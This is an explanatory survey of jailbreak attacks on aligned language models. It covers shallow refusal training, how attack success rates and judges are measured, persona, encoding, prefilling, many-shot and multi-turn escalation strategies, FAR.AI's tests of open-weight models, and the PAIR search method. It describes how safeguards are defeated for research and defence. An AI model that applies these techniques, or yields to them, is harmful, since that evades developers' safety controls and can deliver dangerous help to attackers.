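# Gradient-based, reinforcement-learning and prompt-engineering attacks on aligned language models: mechanisms, costs, success rates and classification

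## What a jailbreak is and how its success is measured

A jailbreak is an input that makes a language model such as ChatGPT or Claude give an answer its developer trained it to refuse, for example help with weapons or fraud. People write some jailbreaks by hand and use programs to find others. These programs either use the model's gradients, which show how a small change to the input would change the output, or train a second language model through reinforcement learning to write the attacks.

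Definitions of "jailbreak" vary. *SoK* (Hong, Wu and colleagues, 2025), a review of 272 studies, defines a jailbreak prompt by what it attempts, whether or not it works. It is clearer to call the attempt an attack and to keep "jailbreak" for an attack that succeeds. An attack is universal if it works on many different requests, a distinction that has had practical consequences. In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to two of its Claude models, and the company disabled both for all customers. According to Willison (2026), a jailbreak that Anthropic classified as potentially "narrow, non-universal" had triggered the order.

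### Why a model refuses, and why it can be made not to

A language model works on tokens, pieces of text that are each a word or part of a word. From the tokens so far it computes a probability for every token that could come next. Software picks one, adds it to the text and runs the model again. The probability of a whole answer y to an input x is therefore a product:

P(y | x) = P(y₁ | x) · P(y₂ | x, y₁) · P(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) · …

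The software usually picks each token at random, in line with the probabilities, so the same input can produce a refusal one time and an answer the next. Each token's probability also depends on all the tokens before it, so the opening words of an answer strongly influence the rest.

Refusal training comes after pretraining, in which the model learns to predict text from an enormous collection that includes harmful material. In supervised fine-tuning, developers adjust the model's weights to make example answers, including refusals, more probable. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers, and training then favours the kind they preferred. Both methods make the model likely to refuse a harmful request, but neither includes a step that deletes what it learned in pretraining.

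Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, examined which part of an answer safety training affects. They gave 330 harmful instructions to two small chat models. Llama-2-7B-Chat opened 96.1% of its answers with one of two stock refusal phrases, and a Gemma 7B model opened 96.7% with a single one. The researchers then took the base versions of these models, which had no safety training, and forced every answer to begin with a refusal phrase. With the most effective phrase, the share of harmful answers fell from 68.6% to 2.1% for the Llama base model and from 85.4% to 1.0% for the Gemma one. The base models had already learned that, in ordinary prose, people who write "I cannot" seldom go on to do the thing. Training can therefore make a model look safe just by making it likely to open with a refusal.

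Safety training seems to change mainly the first few tokens of a model's answer. Qi and colleagues compared trained and base models token by token on harmful answers prepared in advance, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. The divergence was large over the first few tokens and much smaller afterwards. They attribute this to how the models are trained. Human demonstrators hardly ever write an answer that starts to comply and then refuses, and reinforcement learning scores only the model's own answers, which soon stop opening harmfully, so the later tokens get little correction. When the researchers supplied the first few tokens of a harmful answer, the rate at which the trained models produced harmful content rose from near zero to over 50%.

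In a fine-tuning experiment in the same paper, six gradient steps on 100 harmful examples raised Llama-2-7B-Chat's rate of harmful answers from 1.5% to 87.9%. That is too little training to plausibly teach the model the content of those answers, so the content was probably in the model all along. Similarly, according to the literature summarised in *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing* (2026), a model may still represent a request as harmful internally while answering it, so recognising harm and refusing appear to be separate processes. *Deep Ignorance* (2025), by contrast, describes models whose developers filtered dangerous text out of the pretraining data, which leaves less for an attacker to recover.

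Safety training has changed since Llama 2 and the first Gemma. Qi and colleagues extended its effect to later tokens by training on answers that begin harmfully and then turn to refusal. A year later, *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2025) still judged that most safety training relied too heavily on the first few tokens. Refusal is also no longer the only aim of safety training. OpenAI's *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) describes a reward, used for GPT-5, that penalises unsafe output according to its severity and credits any help the model can safely give. *ALTSTEER* (2026) describes this as part of a broader move towards explanations and safer alternatives. A model trained this way can reply at length to a dangerous request without refusing or revealing anything dangerous, and a measure of attack success should not count such a reply as a jailbreak.

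Commercial services add filters around the model. The defence in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) uses one classifier to check the user's input and another to check the answer as the model produces it. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Perez and Sharma, 2026) presents a successor that checks the question and answer together, because an answer can look innocent out of context. A classifier that needs little compute screens all traffic and passes suspicious exchanges to one that needs more, and part of the system examines the model's internal activity directly. The system refuses 0.05% of production traffic. In more than 1,700 hours of testing, no attack got answers to all eight test queries in detail comparable to an unprotected model's. This result does not rule out attacks that work on some of the eight.

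In studies of commercial services that add filters to a model, the "target model" is the model and its filters together. An attack has to get past the model's refusal and every filter, so a success rate measured on downloaded weights alone may be a poor guide to a commercial service built on the same model.

### Jailbreak and prompt injection

In a jailbreak, the user works against the developer's rules. Prompt injection involves a third party, who works against the user by planting text where a model will read it. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a 2025 post by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter who asks a model to score CVs. One candidate has hidden a line in their CV telling the model to approve it. The attack deceives the recruiter, who has broken no rule.

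Both attacks are possible because a language model receives instructions and data as one stream of tokens. A database can keep commands separate from data, but in a language model, David C writes, "there is only ever 'next token'", so he doubts that developers will ever fully fix the vulnerability.

People often confuse jailbreaking with prompt injection. Willison (2024) complained of seeing "prompt injection" used to mean jailbreaking. In a weblog note titled *Adversarial Machine Learning*, he objected that the US standards institute NIST had classified jailbreaking as a kind of prompt injection in its document of the same name. The edition of that document by Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) has separate chapters for "direct prompting attacks" and "indirect prompt injection", which is closer to the distinction he wanted.

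This difference affects how success is measured. Software can often detect a successful injection by checking for traces such as a deleted file or an unauthorised email, whereas a successful jailbreak produces text that a person or a program must judge for harmfulness. The attack methods overlap considerably. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) used the same general procedure against defences of both kinds.

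### What the attacker can see

Researchers sort attacks by the access they need.

| Access | What the attacker has | Attacks it permits |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Can only send inputs and read outputs | Hand-written prompts, search over readable prompts, attacker models that learn from the target's replies |
| Grey-box | Also sees limited signals, such as the probabilities of output tokens | Searches that change the prompt at random and keep whatever raises the probability of a compliant opening |
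| White-box | Can read the weights and compute gradients | Gradient-guided search over tokens |

An attacker with more access can still use every method in the rows above. Outsiders usually have only the top row's level of access to a closed commercial model, but they can run a gradient search on an open-weight model and send the result to the closed one. Transfer is the success of an attack on a model other than the one the attacker built it on, and it allows a white-box method to be used against a black-box target.

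Papers don't all use the table's labels in the same way. Nasr and colleagues call the middle level a form of black-box access. *Jailbreak Attacks and Defenses Against Large Language Models* (Yi, Liu and colleagues, 2024) classifies attacks on output probabilities as white-box. For predictive systems such as image classifiers, Vassilev and colleagues give the example of a grey-box attacker who knows a model's architecture but not its parameters. Two papers that both report "black-box" results may therefore differ in what the attacker could see.

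An attacker who has the model's weights can also retrain it, as in the six-step experiment. This falls outside the definition above because it changes the model rather than the input, though surveys often list it as a jailbreak.

Vassilev and colleagues justify white-box tests of closed systems, which may seem unrealistic, as a way to test the worst case, including an attacker who knows the system's defences. Such an attacker can mount an adaptive attack, one revised in response to the target's answers or to the design of its defences. Nasr and colleagues also grant the attacker a large computing budget, because they want to know whether a defence can be broken at all. In their view, a defence has failed even if breaking it takes a day on a cluster of graphics processors.

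### Counting successes

The usual measure is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of harmful requests for which an attack gets an answer judged harmful. Suppose a test has n requests and the attack gets up to K answers to each. Write J(q, y) = 1 if the judge decides that answer y gives harmful help with request q, and 0 if not. Then

ASR = (1/n) · Σᵢ maxₜ J(qᵢ, yᵢₜ)

where i runs over the requests and t over the answers to each. The maximum means that one success among the K answers is enough. This is the version that Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, write down as a common one. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026) sets beside it another version, which averages over all the attempts.

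The average success rate over attempts can differ widely from the share of requests on which at least one attempt succeeds. Suppose an attack is tried three times on each of four requests, and it succeeds three times on the first request, once each on the second and third, and never on the fourth. The average over attempts is 5 in 12, or 42%, while the any-of-three rate is 3 in 4, or 75%. Papers report either figure as "ASR" (attack success rate).

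More attempts raise the any-of-K rate even when the attack gets no better. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in K attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ᴷ. Nguyen and colleagues calculate that with p = 1%, at least one of 90 attempts succeeds about 60% of the time. Real attempts are not independent, since many attacks use earlier failures to choose the next attempt and requests differ in difficulty, but the formula still shows why an ASR means little without the number of attempts.

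Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, treat ASR as an estimate of the probability that an attack succeeds on requests of a certain kind, by a standard of harm that the researcher would ideally apply. A survival rate in a clinical trial similarly estimates what a drug would do for patients in general. The judge is a stand-in for the ideal standard of harm, and a precise judge can still be a poor one. The paper's example is a rule that counts an answer as undesirable if it contains the word "hibiscus", which is perfectly precise but unrelated to safety.

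A judge's false positives inflate the measured ASR more when an attack gets more attempts per request. If a target never gives harmful help but the judge wrongly counts 2% of its answers as successful attacks, every measured success is false. The measured ASR is then about 2% with one attempt per request. With 50 attempts and independent errors, it is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64%.

### Three kinds of judge

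A person can act as judge, but reading thousands of answers is slow, so most studies automate the job.

The simplest judge checks an answer against a list of refusal phrases and counts the attack as a success if none appear. The 2023 study that introduced the GCG algorithm used this method. It takes little compute and is easy to reproduce, but because it checks only for the absence of certain phrases, it would also count nonsense, an answer that merely repeats the question, or a careful safe-completion as a success.

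A trained classifier learns from labelled examples to sort answers into harmful and harmless. Nguyen and colleagues tested with one trained on pairs of answers that people had ranked. It gives each answer a risk score, and a score above 0.5 counts as a success. A classifier can catch nonsense that the phrase list misses. In *JailMeter*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out that classifiers depend on their training data and cope badly with the variety of answers that different attacks produce.

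The third kind of judge, now the most common, is a general language model with a rubric, a set of written instructions for marking. The rubric of StrongREJECT, a 2024 benchmark, asks whether the answer is a refusal (r = 1 if so, otherwise 0), how specific it is (s, from 1 to 5) and how convincing (c, from 1 to 5). Nguyen and colleagues give the combined score as

z = (1 − r) · (s + c − 2) / 8

which runs from 0 to 1, and they count an answer as a success when z exceeds 0.5. Judges of this type have their own weakness. Many attacks make the target wrap its answer in a story or some other padding, and Huang and colleagues report that this irrelevant material distorts the marking.

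The three methods can give different results for the same answer. Suppose a developer has trained a cooking assistant never to explain how to make onion soup, and an attack produces this answer: "I'm sorry you have a cold. Onion soup is a classic remedy. Soften some onions, add stock, simmer and serve." The phrase list contains "I'm sorry", so the answer counts as a refusal and the attack as a failure. A classifier trained on recipes scores the answer at 0.8 because of its ingredients and cooking verbs, which counts as a success. The rubric model records no refusal but rates the answer as vague, with s = 2 and c = 3, so z = 3/8, or 0.375, and the attack again counts as a failure.

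If we delete the first sentence, the instructions for the soup don't change, but the phrase list's verdict changes to success. Lowering the rubric's threshold from 0.5 to 0.3 would also reverse the rubric's verdict. The two methods can differ widely in real tests too. For one family of attacks, Nguyen and colleagues measured a success rate of 96.0% with a phrase list and 2.7% with a rubric model.

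The disagreement over tools reflects a disagreement over what should count as a successful attack. Some studies check whether the target refused, while others check whether its answer is toxic or breaks the provider's usage policy. Huang and colleagues argue for a stricter test, under which an attack succeeds only if the target answers the harmful request as completely as it would answer a harmless one. This seems closest to the ordinary meaning of a jailbreak, but it ignores severity, and a partial answer to a very dangerous question could matter more than a full answer to a mild one. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* concludes that no judging strategy clearly agrees best with human judgments.

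The judge is one of several settings that affect an attack success rate (ASR). *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* (2026) cites evidence that the model's size, its system prompt and the attack budget also change it. Hong and colleagues therefore tie each ASR to a specific combination of model, attack, defence, set of requests and judge, most of which is missing from a statement such as "the attack has an ASR of 90%".

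### The loop behind automated attacks

Most automated attacks follow the same basic loop, which Nasr and colleagues describe in four steps. The attacker proposes candidate inputs, scores each by how close it comes to the goal, selects the most promising, and updates the search to produce better candidates in the next round. The loop stops when a candidate works or the budget runs out.

As a harmless example, a program might search for a prompt that makes a model begin its answer to a question about the capital of France with "marmalade". The program proposes eight versions of the question, each with different extra words, and scores them by the probability the model gives to "marmalade" as the first token. Seven versions might score close to zero and one might reach 0.1%. The program then makes eight variations on that one, and the best of these may reach 0.4%. After enough rounds, "marmalade"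 may become the most likely opening. A score that rises in small steps helps the search greatly because it separates prompts that are close to working from those that are not. An attacker with black-box access cannot see the probabilities and has to build a score from the replies alone, often by asking another language model to rate them.

During an attack, a score guides the search, and at the end a judge determines whether the attack succeeded. Using the same model for both can inflate the measured success rate, because a search that runs long enough against a flawed scorer will find inputs that exploit its flaws. Nasr and colleagues warn that automated judges can be manipulated in this way, and they checked their successful attacks by hand. Nguyen and colleagues advise keeping the final judge separate where possible, and disclose that in their own tests one model both guided some of the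 attacks and judged the results.

Gradient methods, of which GCG is the best known, use the target's gradients to find promising single-token substitutions and keep those that make the target more likely to begin its reply with a chosen opening. Reinforcement-learning methods have an attacker model write the candidates and update its weights using the score as a reward. In prompt-writing methods, people or programs draft candidates in readable language, see how the target replies, and reword the ones that came closest to succeeding.

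## Hand-written prompt strategies and why they work

Users wrote the first ChatGPT jailbreaks by hand and shared them on social media. *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) proposed two explanations for why these prompts worked. The first is competing objectives, where the model is trained to be both helpful and safe, and a prompt can make these goals conflict. The second is mismatched generalisation, where the model can handle kinds of input that its safety training did not cover.

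### Two ways for safety training to fail

Chat models are trained to predict text, follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. These goals are compatible on most inputs. An attacker looks for an input where they conflict, so that the model can refuse only by disobeying a harmless-looking instruction or writing something that almost never appears in ordinary text.

Wei and colleagues trace the conflict to the training objective itself. Their example is InstructGPT, the OpenAI model whose training method GPT-4 inherited. Its reinforcement learning from human feedback also penalised the model for drifting from its earlier self. In simplified form, training maximises the average of

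r(x, y) − β · log [π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)]

where r is the reward for answer y to input x, π is the model in training, π₀ is the model before this stage, and β sets the penalty for drift. The real objective also had a term for predicting ordinary text. Without that term, the best possible model has a known form, in which the odds of one answer against another are

odds after training = odds before training × exp[(difference in reward) / β]

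Suppose the reward for refusing a certain request multiplies the odds of refusal by 150. If the earlier model was as likely to refuse as to answer, the trained one refuses 150 times in 151. An attacker then rewords the request so that the earlier model would have answered 1,000 times for every refusal. If the rewards stay the same, the odds of refusal are now 150 to 1,000, and the trained model refuses only 13% of the time. Real training doesn't match the formula on every input, but the formula shows how a prompt can outweigh safety training without removing it. It doesn't include the number of parameters, which fits Wei and colleagues' argument that a bigger model would not solve the problem.

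Mismatched generalisation occurs because pretraining covers far more text, and more varied text, than safety training does, so a model acquires skills that it was never trained to use safely. For example, large models learn from the web to read Base64, a standard way of writing computer data as letters and digits, but their safety training probably contains few harmful requests written in Base64.

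### Testing the two explanations

Wei and colleagues tried 30 methods on GPT-4, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude v1.3, all current in spring 2023. The main test used 32 harmful requests from OpenAI's and Anthropic's safety testing, so both companies had already worked on refusing similar requests. The researchers labelled every answer by hand. They counted an on-topic answer as a success even if it was wrong or poor, and a garbled or off-topic one as unclear.

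| Method | GPT-4 | Claude v1.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 3% | 0% |
| Ask for a set, cheerful opening | 22% | 0% |
| Ask for "Hello!" as the opening | 6% | 0% |
| Forbid the usual wording of refusals | 25% | 16% |
| The same rules, reversed | 0% | 0% |
| Base64 for both request and answer | 34% | 38% |
| Base64 for the request only | 9% | 0% |
| Base64 for the answer only | 6% | 3% |
| Cheerful opening, forbidden wording and Base64 together | 56% | 66% |
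| Those three plus rules on style, format and type of document | 94% | 81% |

The two rows on the wording of refusals are the best evidence for competing objectives. Both prompts contain a list of rules, but only one list makes a refusal hard to phrase. With that list, GPT-4 complied with 8 of 32 requests and Claude with 5, while neither complied with any under the reversed list. The comparison of openings is weaker evidence because GPT-4 had only 7 successes with one opening and 2 with the other, and Claude had none with either.

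In the most telling comparison for mismatched generalisation, the more capable model was open to an attack that the weaker one could not understand. GPT-4 could read Base64 and answered about a third of the encoded requests, whereas GPT-3.5 Turbo could not read it and gave unclear replies to 91% of them.

But the two explanations are hard to separate. Encoding both the request and the answer in Base64 worked far better than encoding either alone. Wei and colleagues take this as a sign that the opening of the answer influences whether the model refuses, which would also explain why asking for a cheerful opening works. A Base64 attack therefore seems to exploit both weaknesses. The researchers also had no access to the companies' training data, so they could only infer what safety training had left out. Two years later, *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language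 Models* (2025) still called the two explanations a "prominent hypothesis" and described the reasons for particular failures as poorly understood. It tries to refine the hypothesis by examining which domains of language each stage of training covers.

Combining methods can succeed on more requests than the separate methods do in total, at least on Claude. Alone, the cheerful opening, the forbidden wording and Base64 succeeded on 0, 5 and 12 of the 32 requests, or 17 different requests at most. Together they succeeded on 21, including at least four on which every method had failed alone. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) builds on this effect by combining techniques that each fail alone. It treats success as evidence of mismatched generalisation, because the combined prompt is less like anything in the safety training. But competing objectives would also predict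 this result, since each technique makes a refusal less likely, so the success of combined attacks doesn't show which explanation is right.

The attacks also worked beyond the 32 requests. Wei and colleagues ran their three best attacks on 317 more requests, generated by GPT-4, that neither GPT-4 nor Claude would answer when asked plainly. The strongest combination succeeded on 93% of these with GPT-4 and 87% with Claude.

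### Personas, stories and reasons

In a persona attack, the user asks the model to speak as a character who has no rules. In a fiction attack, the user requests the harmful material as part of a story, poem or article. Persona attacks mainly exploit competing objectives, because the prompt gives detailed instructions for playing the part and a refusal would break character. The "DAN" prompt also included an instruction to begin answers with the character's name, which made the usual opening of a refusal less likely.

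Asking for an unusual kind of document may instead work because safety training did not cover it. Wei and colleagues call this mismatched generalisation and give requests for an encyclopedia article as an example. Asking for an encyclopedia article worked on 38% of requests to GPT-4 and none to Claude, while asking for a poem worked on 12% with both models.

Training aimed at one strategy can stop it. Anthropic had apparently trained Claude v1.3 to refuse harmful role play, and a public persona prompt that succeeded on 75% of requests with GPT-4 succeeded on none with Claude. However, Claude also refused a harmless question when a persona prompt surrounded it. The protection was also narrow, since for each of the 32 requests, at least one of the 28 attacks that Wei and colleagues counted still worked on Claude.

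A persuasive prompt leaves the model in its own role and gives it a reason to help. The user may claim to be a teacher, a researcher or a member of the developer's staff. This exploits competing objectives and is hard to train against, because such claims are sometimes true and a model that ignored them all would fail many honest users. The model also cannot check them. A developer can verify a customer's identity outside the conversation and grant any extra permissions through the account, rather than in response to claims in the prompt.

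### Writing the start of the answer

In the cheerful-opening attack, the user only asks the model to begin its answer in a certain way, and the model can decline. Some developers' programming interfaces instead let a customer write the first words of the answer, which the model then continues. This feature, called prefilling, has ordinary uses, such as making the model reply in a fixed format. Anyone who runs a model from downloaded weights can also prefill its answers, because they control all the text that goes into it.

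Since an answer's probability is a product over its tokens, it splits into one factor for the opening and one for the rest:

P(answer | request) = P(opening | request) · P(rest | request, opening)

Suppose safety training has cut the chance of a compliant opening to 1 in 1,000, but the model still gives the harmful answer 90% of the time after such an opening. When asked directly, it gives that answer by this route 0.09% of the time. If the attacker prefills the opening, the rate rises to 90%. Qi and colleagues found that safety training mainly changes the first few tokens, which is roughly the weakness that prefilling exploits. In Wei and colleagues' terms, prefilling is a pure case of competing objectives, because only the model's tendency to continue text coherently opposes the refusal.

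A developer can block this attack on its own service by not accepting prefilled answers. For models that others will download, the defence has to be in the weights. Qi and colleagues attempted this by extending refusal training to later tokens.

### Disguising the request

Encoding, translation and splitting all disguise a harmful request, and all mainly exploit mismatched generalisation. They work only if the disguise gets past the safety training and any filters while the model can still work out the task.

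Three of the encodings Wei and colleagues tested on GPT-4 show this trade-off. Leetspeak replaces letters with similar-looking numbers and symbols. GPT-4 could nearly always read it, and it refused 84% of the requests and answered 9%. With Base64, it refused 66% and answered 34%. ROT13, which moves each letter 13 places along the alphabet ("soup" becomes "fbhc"), hid the requests best but was also the hardest to read. With ROT13, 62% of the replies were unclear, 22% were refusals and 16% were harmful answers. Among the clear replies, GPT-4 complied with 5 of 12 requests in ROT13 and 11 of 32 in Base64. These numbers are small, but they fit the idea that a stronger disguise gets past refusal more often but also makes the model more likely to misunderstand the request.

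As models improve, attacks that use encoded requests may become easier or harder. Wei and colleagues suggested that a successor to GPT-4 might read ROT13 reliably, which would remove the attacker's main difficulty with it. But a model that decodes requests better may also be better at recognising harmful ones. A small model that screens a large one's traffic but can't decode Base64 will let through encoded requests that the large model understands. Wei and colleagues therefore argue for "safety-capability parity", meaning that the safety mechanisms should be as sophisticated as the model they protect. A simpler measure is to block or decode unusual encodings before they reach the model, since few customers need to use them.

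Rare languages work in much the same way. A model may have learned a language from a modest amount of web text, while nearly all its safety training was in English and a few other major languages. Developers had reported that safety training carries over between languages, but Wei and colleagues see the success of Base64 as a reason for caution about how far it does. A model that knows a language poorly will also answer poorly in it, which limits what the attacker gains. Safety training in more languages makes the attack less effective, and a filter can translate a request before classifying it.

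Splitting attacks break a request into pieces. In the simplest version, the attacker cuts up the sensitive words and has the model rejoin them. Wei and colleagues had GPT-4 choose which words to cut, an early step towards automated rewriting. The attack succeeded on 34% of requests with GPT-4 and 59% with Claude, but it didn't work on GPT-3.5 Turbo, which could not handle the more complex prompts. A filter that reassembles the text before classifying it, or that checks the answer as well as the request, should catch many of these attacks.

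An attacker can also split a harmful task into questions that are each harmless and combine the answers afterwards. Neither of Wei and colleagues' explanations fits this well, because the model has no reason to refuse any of the questions, and answering them is not a failure of its safety training. Only the combined answers are harmful, and the model may never receive them together.

### Many examples in one prompt

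Language models pick up patterns from their input. Given a few English words, each followed by its French equivalent, a model will usually translate the next word without being told to. An attacker can use this by filling a prompt with invented exchanges in which an assistant answers every question, then adding the real request. For the cooking assistant that must not explain onion soup, the examples might show an assistant explaining a hundred other forbidden soups.

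The model's tendency to continue the pattern conflicts with its tendency to refuse, so this is a case of competing objectives. Mismatched generalisation may also contribute if safety training contains few prompts this long. The closest method Wei and colleagues tested, which gave a few examples in JSON format, succeeded on 53% of requests with GPT-4 and none with Claude v1.3. They also tried placing the harmful request in a long series of unrelated ones, which succeeded on 44% with GPT-4 and 47% with Claude. This second method exploits the prompt's unfamiliar form more than any pattern in it.

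Long prompts of this kind are easy to spot. A filter can check the whole input for repeated fake exchanges, and a developer can include such prompts in safety training or limit the length of prompts from new accounts.

### Escalation over several turns

An attacker can also hold a real conversation with the model instead of inventing one. The attacker begins with innocent questions on a related subject, builds on the model's answers, and approaches the forbidden request in stages. The request then looks like the natural next step in a discussion the model has already contributed to. The model's tendency to stay consistent with earlier turns competes with its training to refuse. Safety training may also include few conversations of this kind, though outsiders can seldom check.

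Li, Wulianghai and colleagues (2026), in *SoK: Intent-Oriented Systematization of Multi-Turn LLM Jailbreaks*, reviewed 45 such methods, in a search that ran to August 2026. They exclude single prompts that contain a fabricated dialogue, because the target never replies to the earlier turns. They sort the methods by how the attacker organises the harmful aim:

- Dialogue escalation prepares the ground with earlier turns, as in the case above.
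- Strategy refinement keeps the aim fixed and plans or revises the approach, often in response to refusals.
- Trajectory branching explores several related conversations and uses what happens in one to steer the others.
- Session splitting spreads parts of the task over separate conversations and combines the answers outside them.

Many of the 45 methods rely on attacker models instead of people, and a method can belong to more than one class. Two reviewers classified the methods independently, agreed on 40, and settled the other five by discussion.

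Multi-turn attacks send more messages than single prompts, so their success might come from persistence alone. Li and colleagues tested this with a "foot-in-the-door" method, which escalates gradually from safe topics to more sensitive ones. They compared it with asking once and with repeating the request, slightly reworded, over a conversation of similar length. On GPT-4o, asking once succeeded on 12% of requests, repetition on 18% and escalation on 71%. On Llama-3.3-70B the rates were 5%, 9% and 44%. Escalation also succeeded far more often than either alternative on the other two models, Llama-3 and DeepSeek-V3, so extra attempts explain little of its advantage in this test.

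In a further experiment, Li and colleagues graded the preparatory questions by how malicious they were and tested three sequences: rising order, random order and mild questions only. On Llama-3, rising order succeeded on 82% of requests, random order on 48% and mild questions on 46%. They report that rising order did best on all seven models, though it only tied for first on three. On both Vicuna models, which are older and easier to attack, mild questions worked just as well, at 96% and 100%. Order seems to matter most for models that are otherwise hard to persuade, though how much it matters varies among them.

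The best pace of escalation also depends on the target model. Averaged over the seven models, an even rise did best, with a final success rate of 90%. On Llama-3, however, it reached 68%, while a schedule that stayed mild for longer and then rose sharply reached 96%. Li and colleagues suggest that a slow start avoids triggering a refusal. A defence tuned to one style of escalation could miss another.

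A defender can catch more of these attacks when its filter covers more of the interaction. A filter that judges each message separately will often miss an escalating conversation, since every step is plausible by itself, but one that reads the whole conversation can detect the escalation. Even that may not be enough against branching and session splitting, where the provider has to link related conversations, for example by account. Li and colleagues argue for this wider monitoring from an analysis of how these attacks work; they ran no controlled tests of branching or splitting. No filter can fully close the gap, because an attacker can use several accounts or put some of the questions to a different company's model.

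### Jailbreaks in circulation

Most people who use a jailbreak can copy an existing one. For *Do Anything Now* (2024), Shen, Chen and colleagues collected 1,405 jailbreak prompts shared online between December 2022 and December 2023. The five most effective had success rates of 95% on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and one had been online for more than 240 days.

Wei and colleagues used a much smaller sample of four prompts, chosen in April 2023 from Jailbreak Chat, a site where users shared and rated jailbreaks. They took the top two prompts on each of the site's two rankings. On GPT-4 the four prompts succeeded on 75%, 53%, 50% and 0% of the 32 requests. On Claude v1.3 three succeeded on none and the fourth on 9%. These results show what a user could find at the top of the site's rankings, but they are weak evidence about its average prompt. One of the four failed on every request to both models, which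 suggests that popularity is an unreliable guide to whether a prompt still works.

A developer can add known public prompts to its safety training and rerun them before each release. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer of open-weight models, seems not to have done this effectively. *Security Stress Test* (Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine, 2026) describes tests of its V4-Pro model by FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation. The testers took a jailbreak posted on social media for an earlier model, DeepSeek-V3.2, and used it unchanged on V4-Pro. It succeeded on every request.

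### FAR.AI's tests of open-weight models

The DeepSeek tests covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks and other terrorism. The researchers used DeepSeek's own programming interface, so they needed no hardware to run the model. When they asked directly, it refused every harmful request. They then tried three attacks:

| Attack | Strategy | Access needed | Attacker's time | Success rate |
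|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public jailbreak | Pretends that the model is in an unrestricted test mode | User's message | 15 minutes | 100% |
| Authority manipulation | Invents a user with special authorisation | User's message and system message | 45 minutes | 99.6% |
| Response prefill | Writes a fake safety check, and the start of a permissive reply, into the answer | User's message, system message and start of the answer | 150 minutes | 99.6% |

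The system message is a set of standing instructions that normally comes from whoever builds a product on the model. The simplest attack did best here, ahead of the two that needed more access and time. Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine don't give the number of requests, but a rate of 99.6% implies at least 223 if it covers all of them. They report that the jailbroken model kept nearly all its usual ability in biology, chemistry and coding, whereas heavily disguising a request can make the answers worse.

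FAR.AI found a similar gap in Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced in October 2026. The model complied with 0.3% of direct requests for help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks (Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine, 2026, *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards*). When the researchers started the model's answer with a short, fixed text, it gave harmful help on up to 99.4% of requests. Because the text was the same for every request, this was a universal attack, which anyone who has the text can reuse without skill. Testing a model only with direct requests can therefore reveal little about its resistance to attack.

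Some closed models have done much better, though others are vulnerable too. In July 2026, FAR.AI tested four leading models against the same set of attacks for *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026). The attacks succeeded against Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, while Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol resisted every attack, up to an estimated cost of $14,000.

### Which controls survive the release of the weights

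On its own service, a developer can block or weaken all three attacks on DeepSeek-V4-Pro. It can stop accepting prefilled answers, which removes the third attack as FAR.AI ran it. It can also refuse to treat claims of authority in a system message as proof, and train the model or a filter on public jailbreaks as they appear. Input and output filters add protection that doesn't depend on the model's refusals, and a provider can close the accounts of users who repeatedly attempt jailbreaks.

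These service controls don't apply to someone who has downloaded the weights. That person decides what goes into the model, can write the start of any answer, and can leave out the filters. The developer can train a better version but, as Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine point out, cannot patch copies that people already have, so a jailbreak that works on one of those copies will keep working on it.

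The only remaining controls are those the developer built into the weights before release. One is deeper refusal training, though an attacker can undo it with further training. Another is to leave dangerous knowledge or skills out of the model, and Moonshot tried a version of this with Kimi K3.1 Pro. According to *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026), the company removed security-related data from two stages of training and kept general coding tasks. It then measured how often the model could write a working exploit for recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel. A version trained with the security data solved 90.5% of the tasks within three attempts, and the released version solved 81.0%. The removal lasts in every downloaded copy unless someone retrains the model, but it lowered the success rate by only about a tenth, probably because much of the skill comes from general programming.

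## Automatic search over readable prompts

A person whose request is refused can read the refusal, guess what went wrong and reword the request. In 2023 researchers began to automate this process. The methods in this section use no gradients and leave the attacker model's weights unchanged. They differ in how much they use the results of earlier attempts. PAIR and TAP show the target's replies to an attacker model, which revises the prompt. GPTFuzzer and one of two methods called AutoDAN create new prompts from the best earlier ones. Best-of-N sampling makes many attempts without using the results of earlier ones.

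### PAIR

Chao, Robey and colleagues (2023), in *Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries*, introduced Prompt Automatic Iterative Refinement, or PAIR. It needs only black-box access to the target. The attacker model starts with standing instructions that state the answer it should obtain, suggest an approach and give some examples. Each round then has four steps:

1. The attacker writes a prompt, along with a short assessment of how the last one did.
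2. The target answers the prompt.
3. A judge reads the prompt and the answer and scores them 1 for a jailbreak or 0 for a failure.
4. After a failure, the program adds the prompt, answer and score to the attacker's conversation, and the next round begins.

For the cooking assistant that must not explain onion soup, the attacker might first write a scene in which a chef teaches an apprentice. The assistant plays the chef but declines to give the recipe, and the judge scores this 0. Because the role worked but the direct question didn't, the attacker keeps the chef and changes how the apprentice asks. The assistant receives only the new prompt, not the earlier attempt, so PAIR is a single-turn attack on the target even though the attacker's own conversation has many turns.

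Chao and colleagues ran 30 of these conversations for each request, of at most three rounds each, so a search used up to 90 queries. They chose many short conversations because most successes came in the first or second round. The conversations used role play, logical argument and appeals to authority. Role play worked best by far, and alone produced 82 of the 88 jailbreaks on Vicuna-13B, an open-weight model with little safety training.

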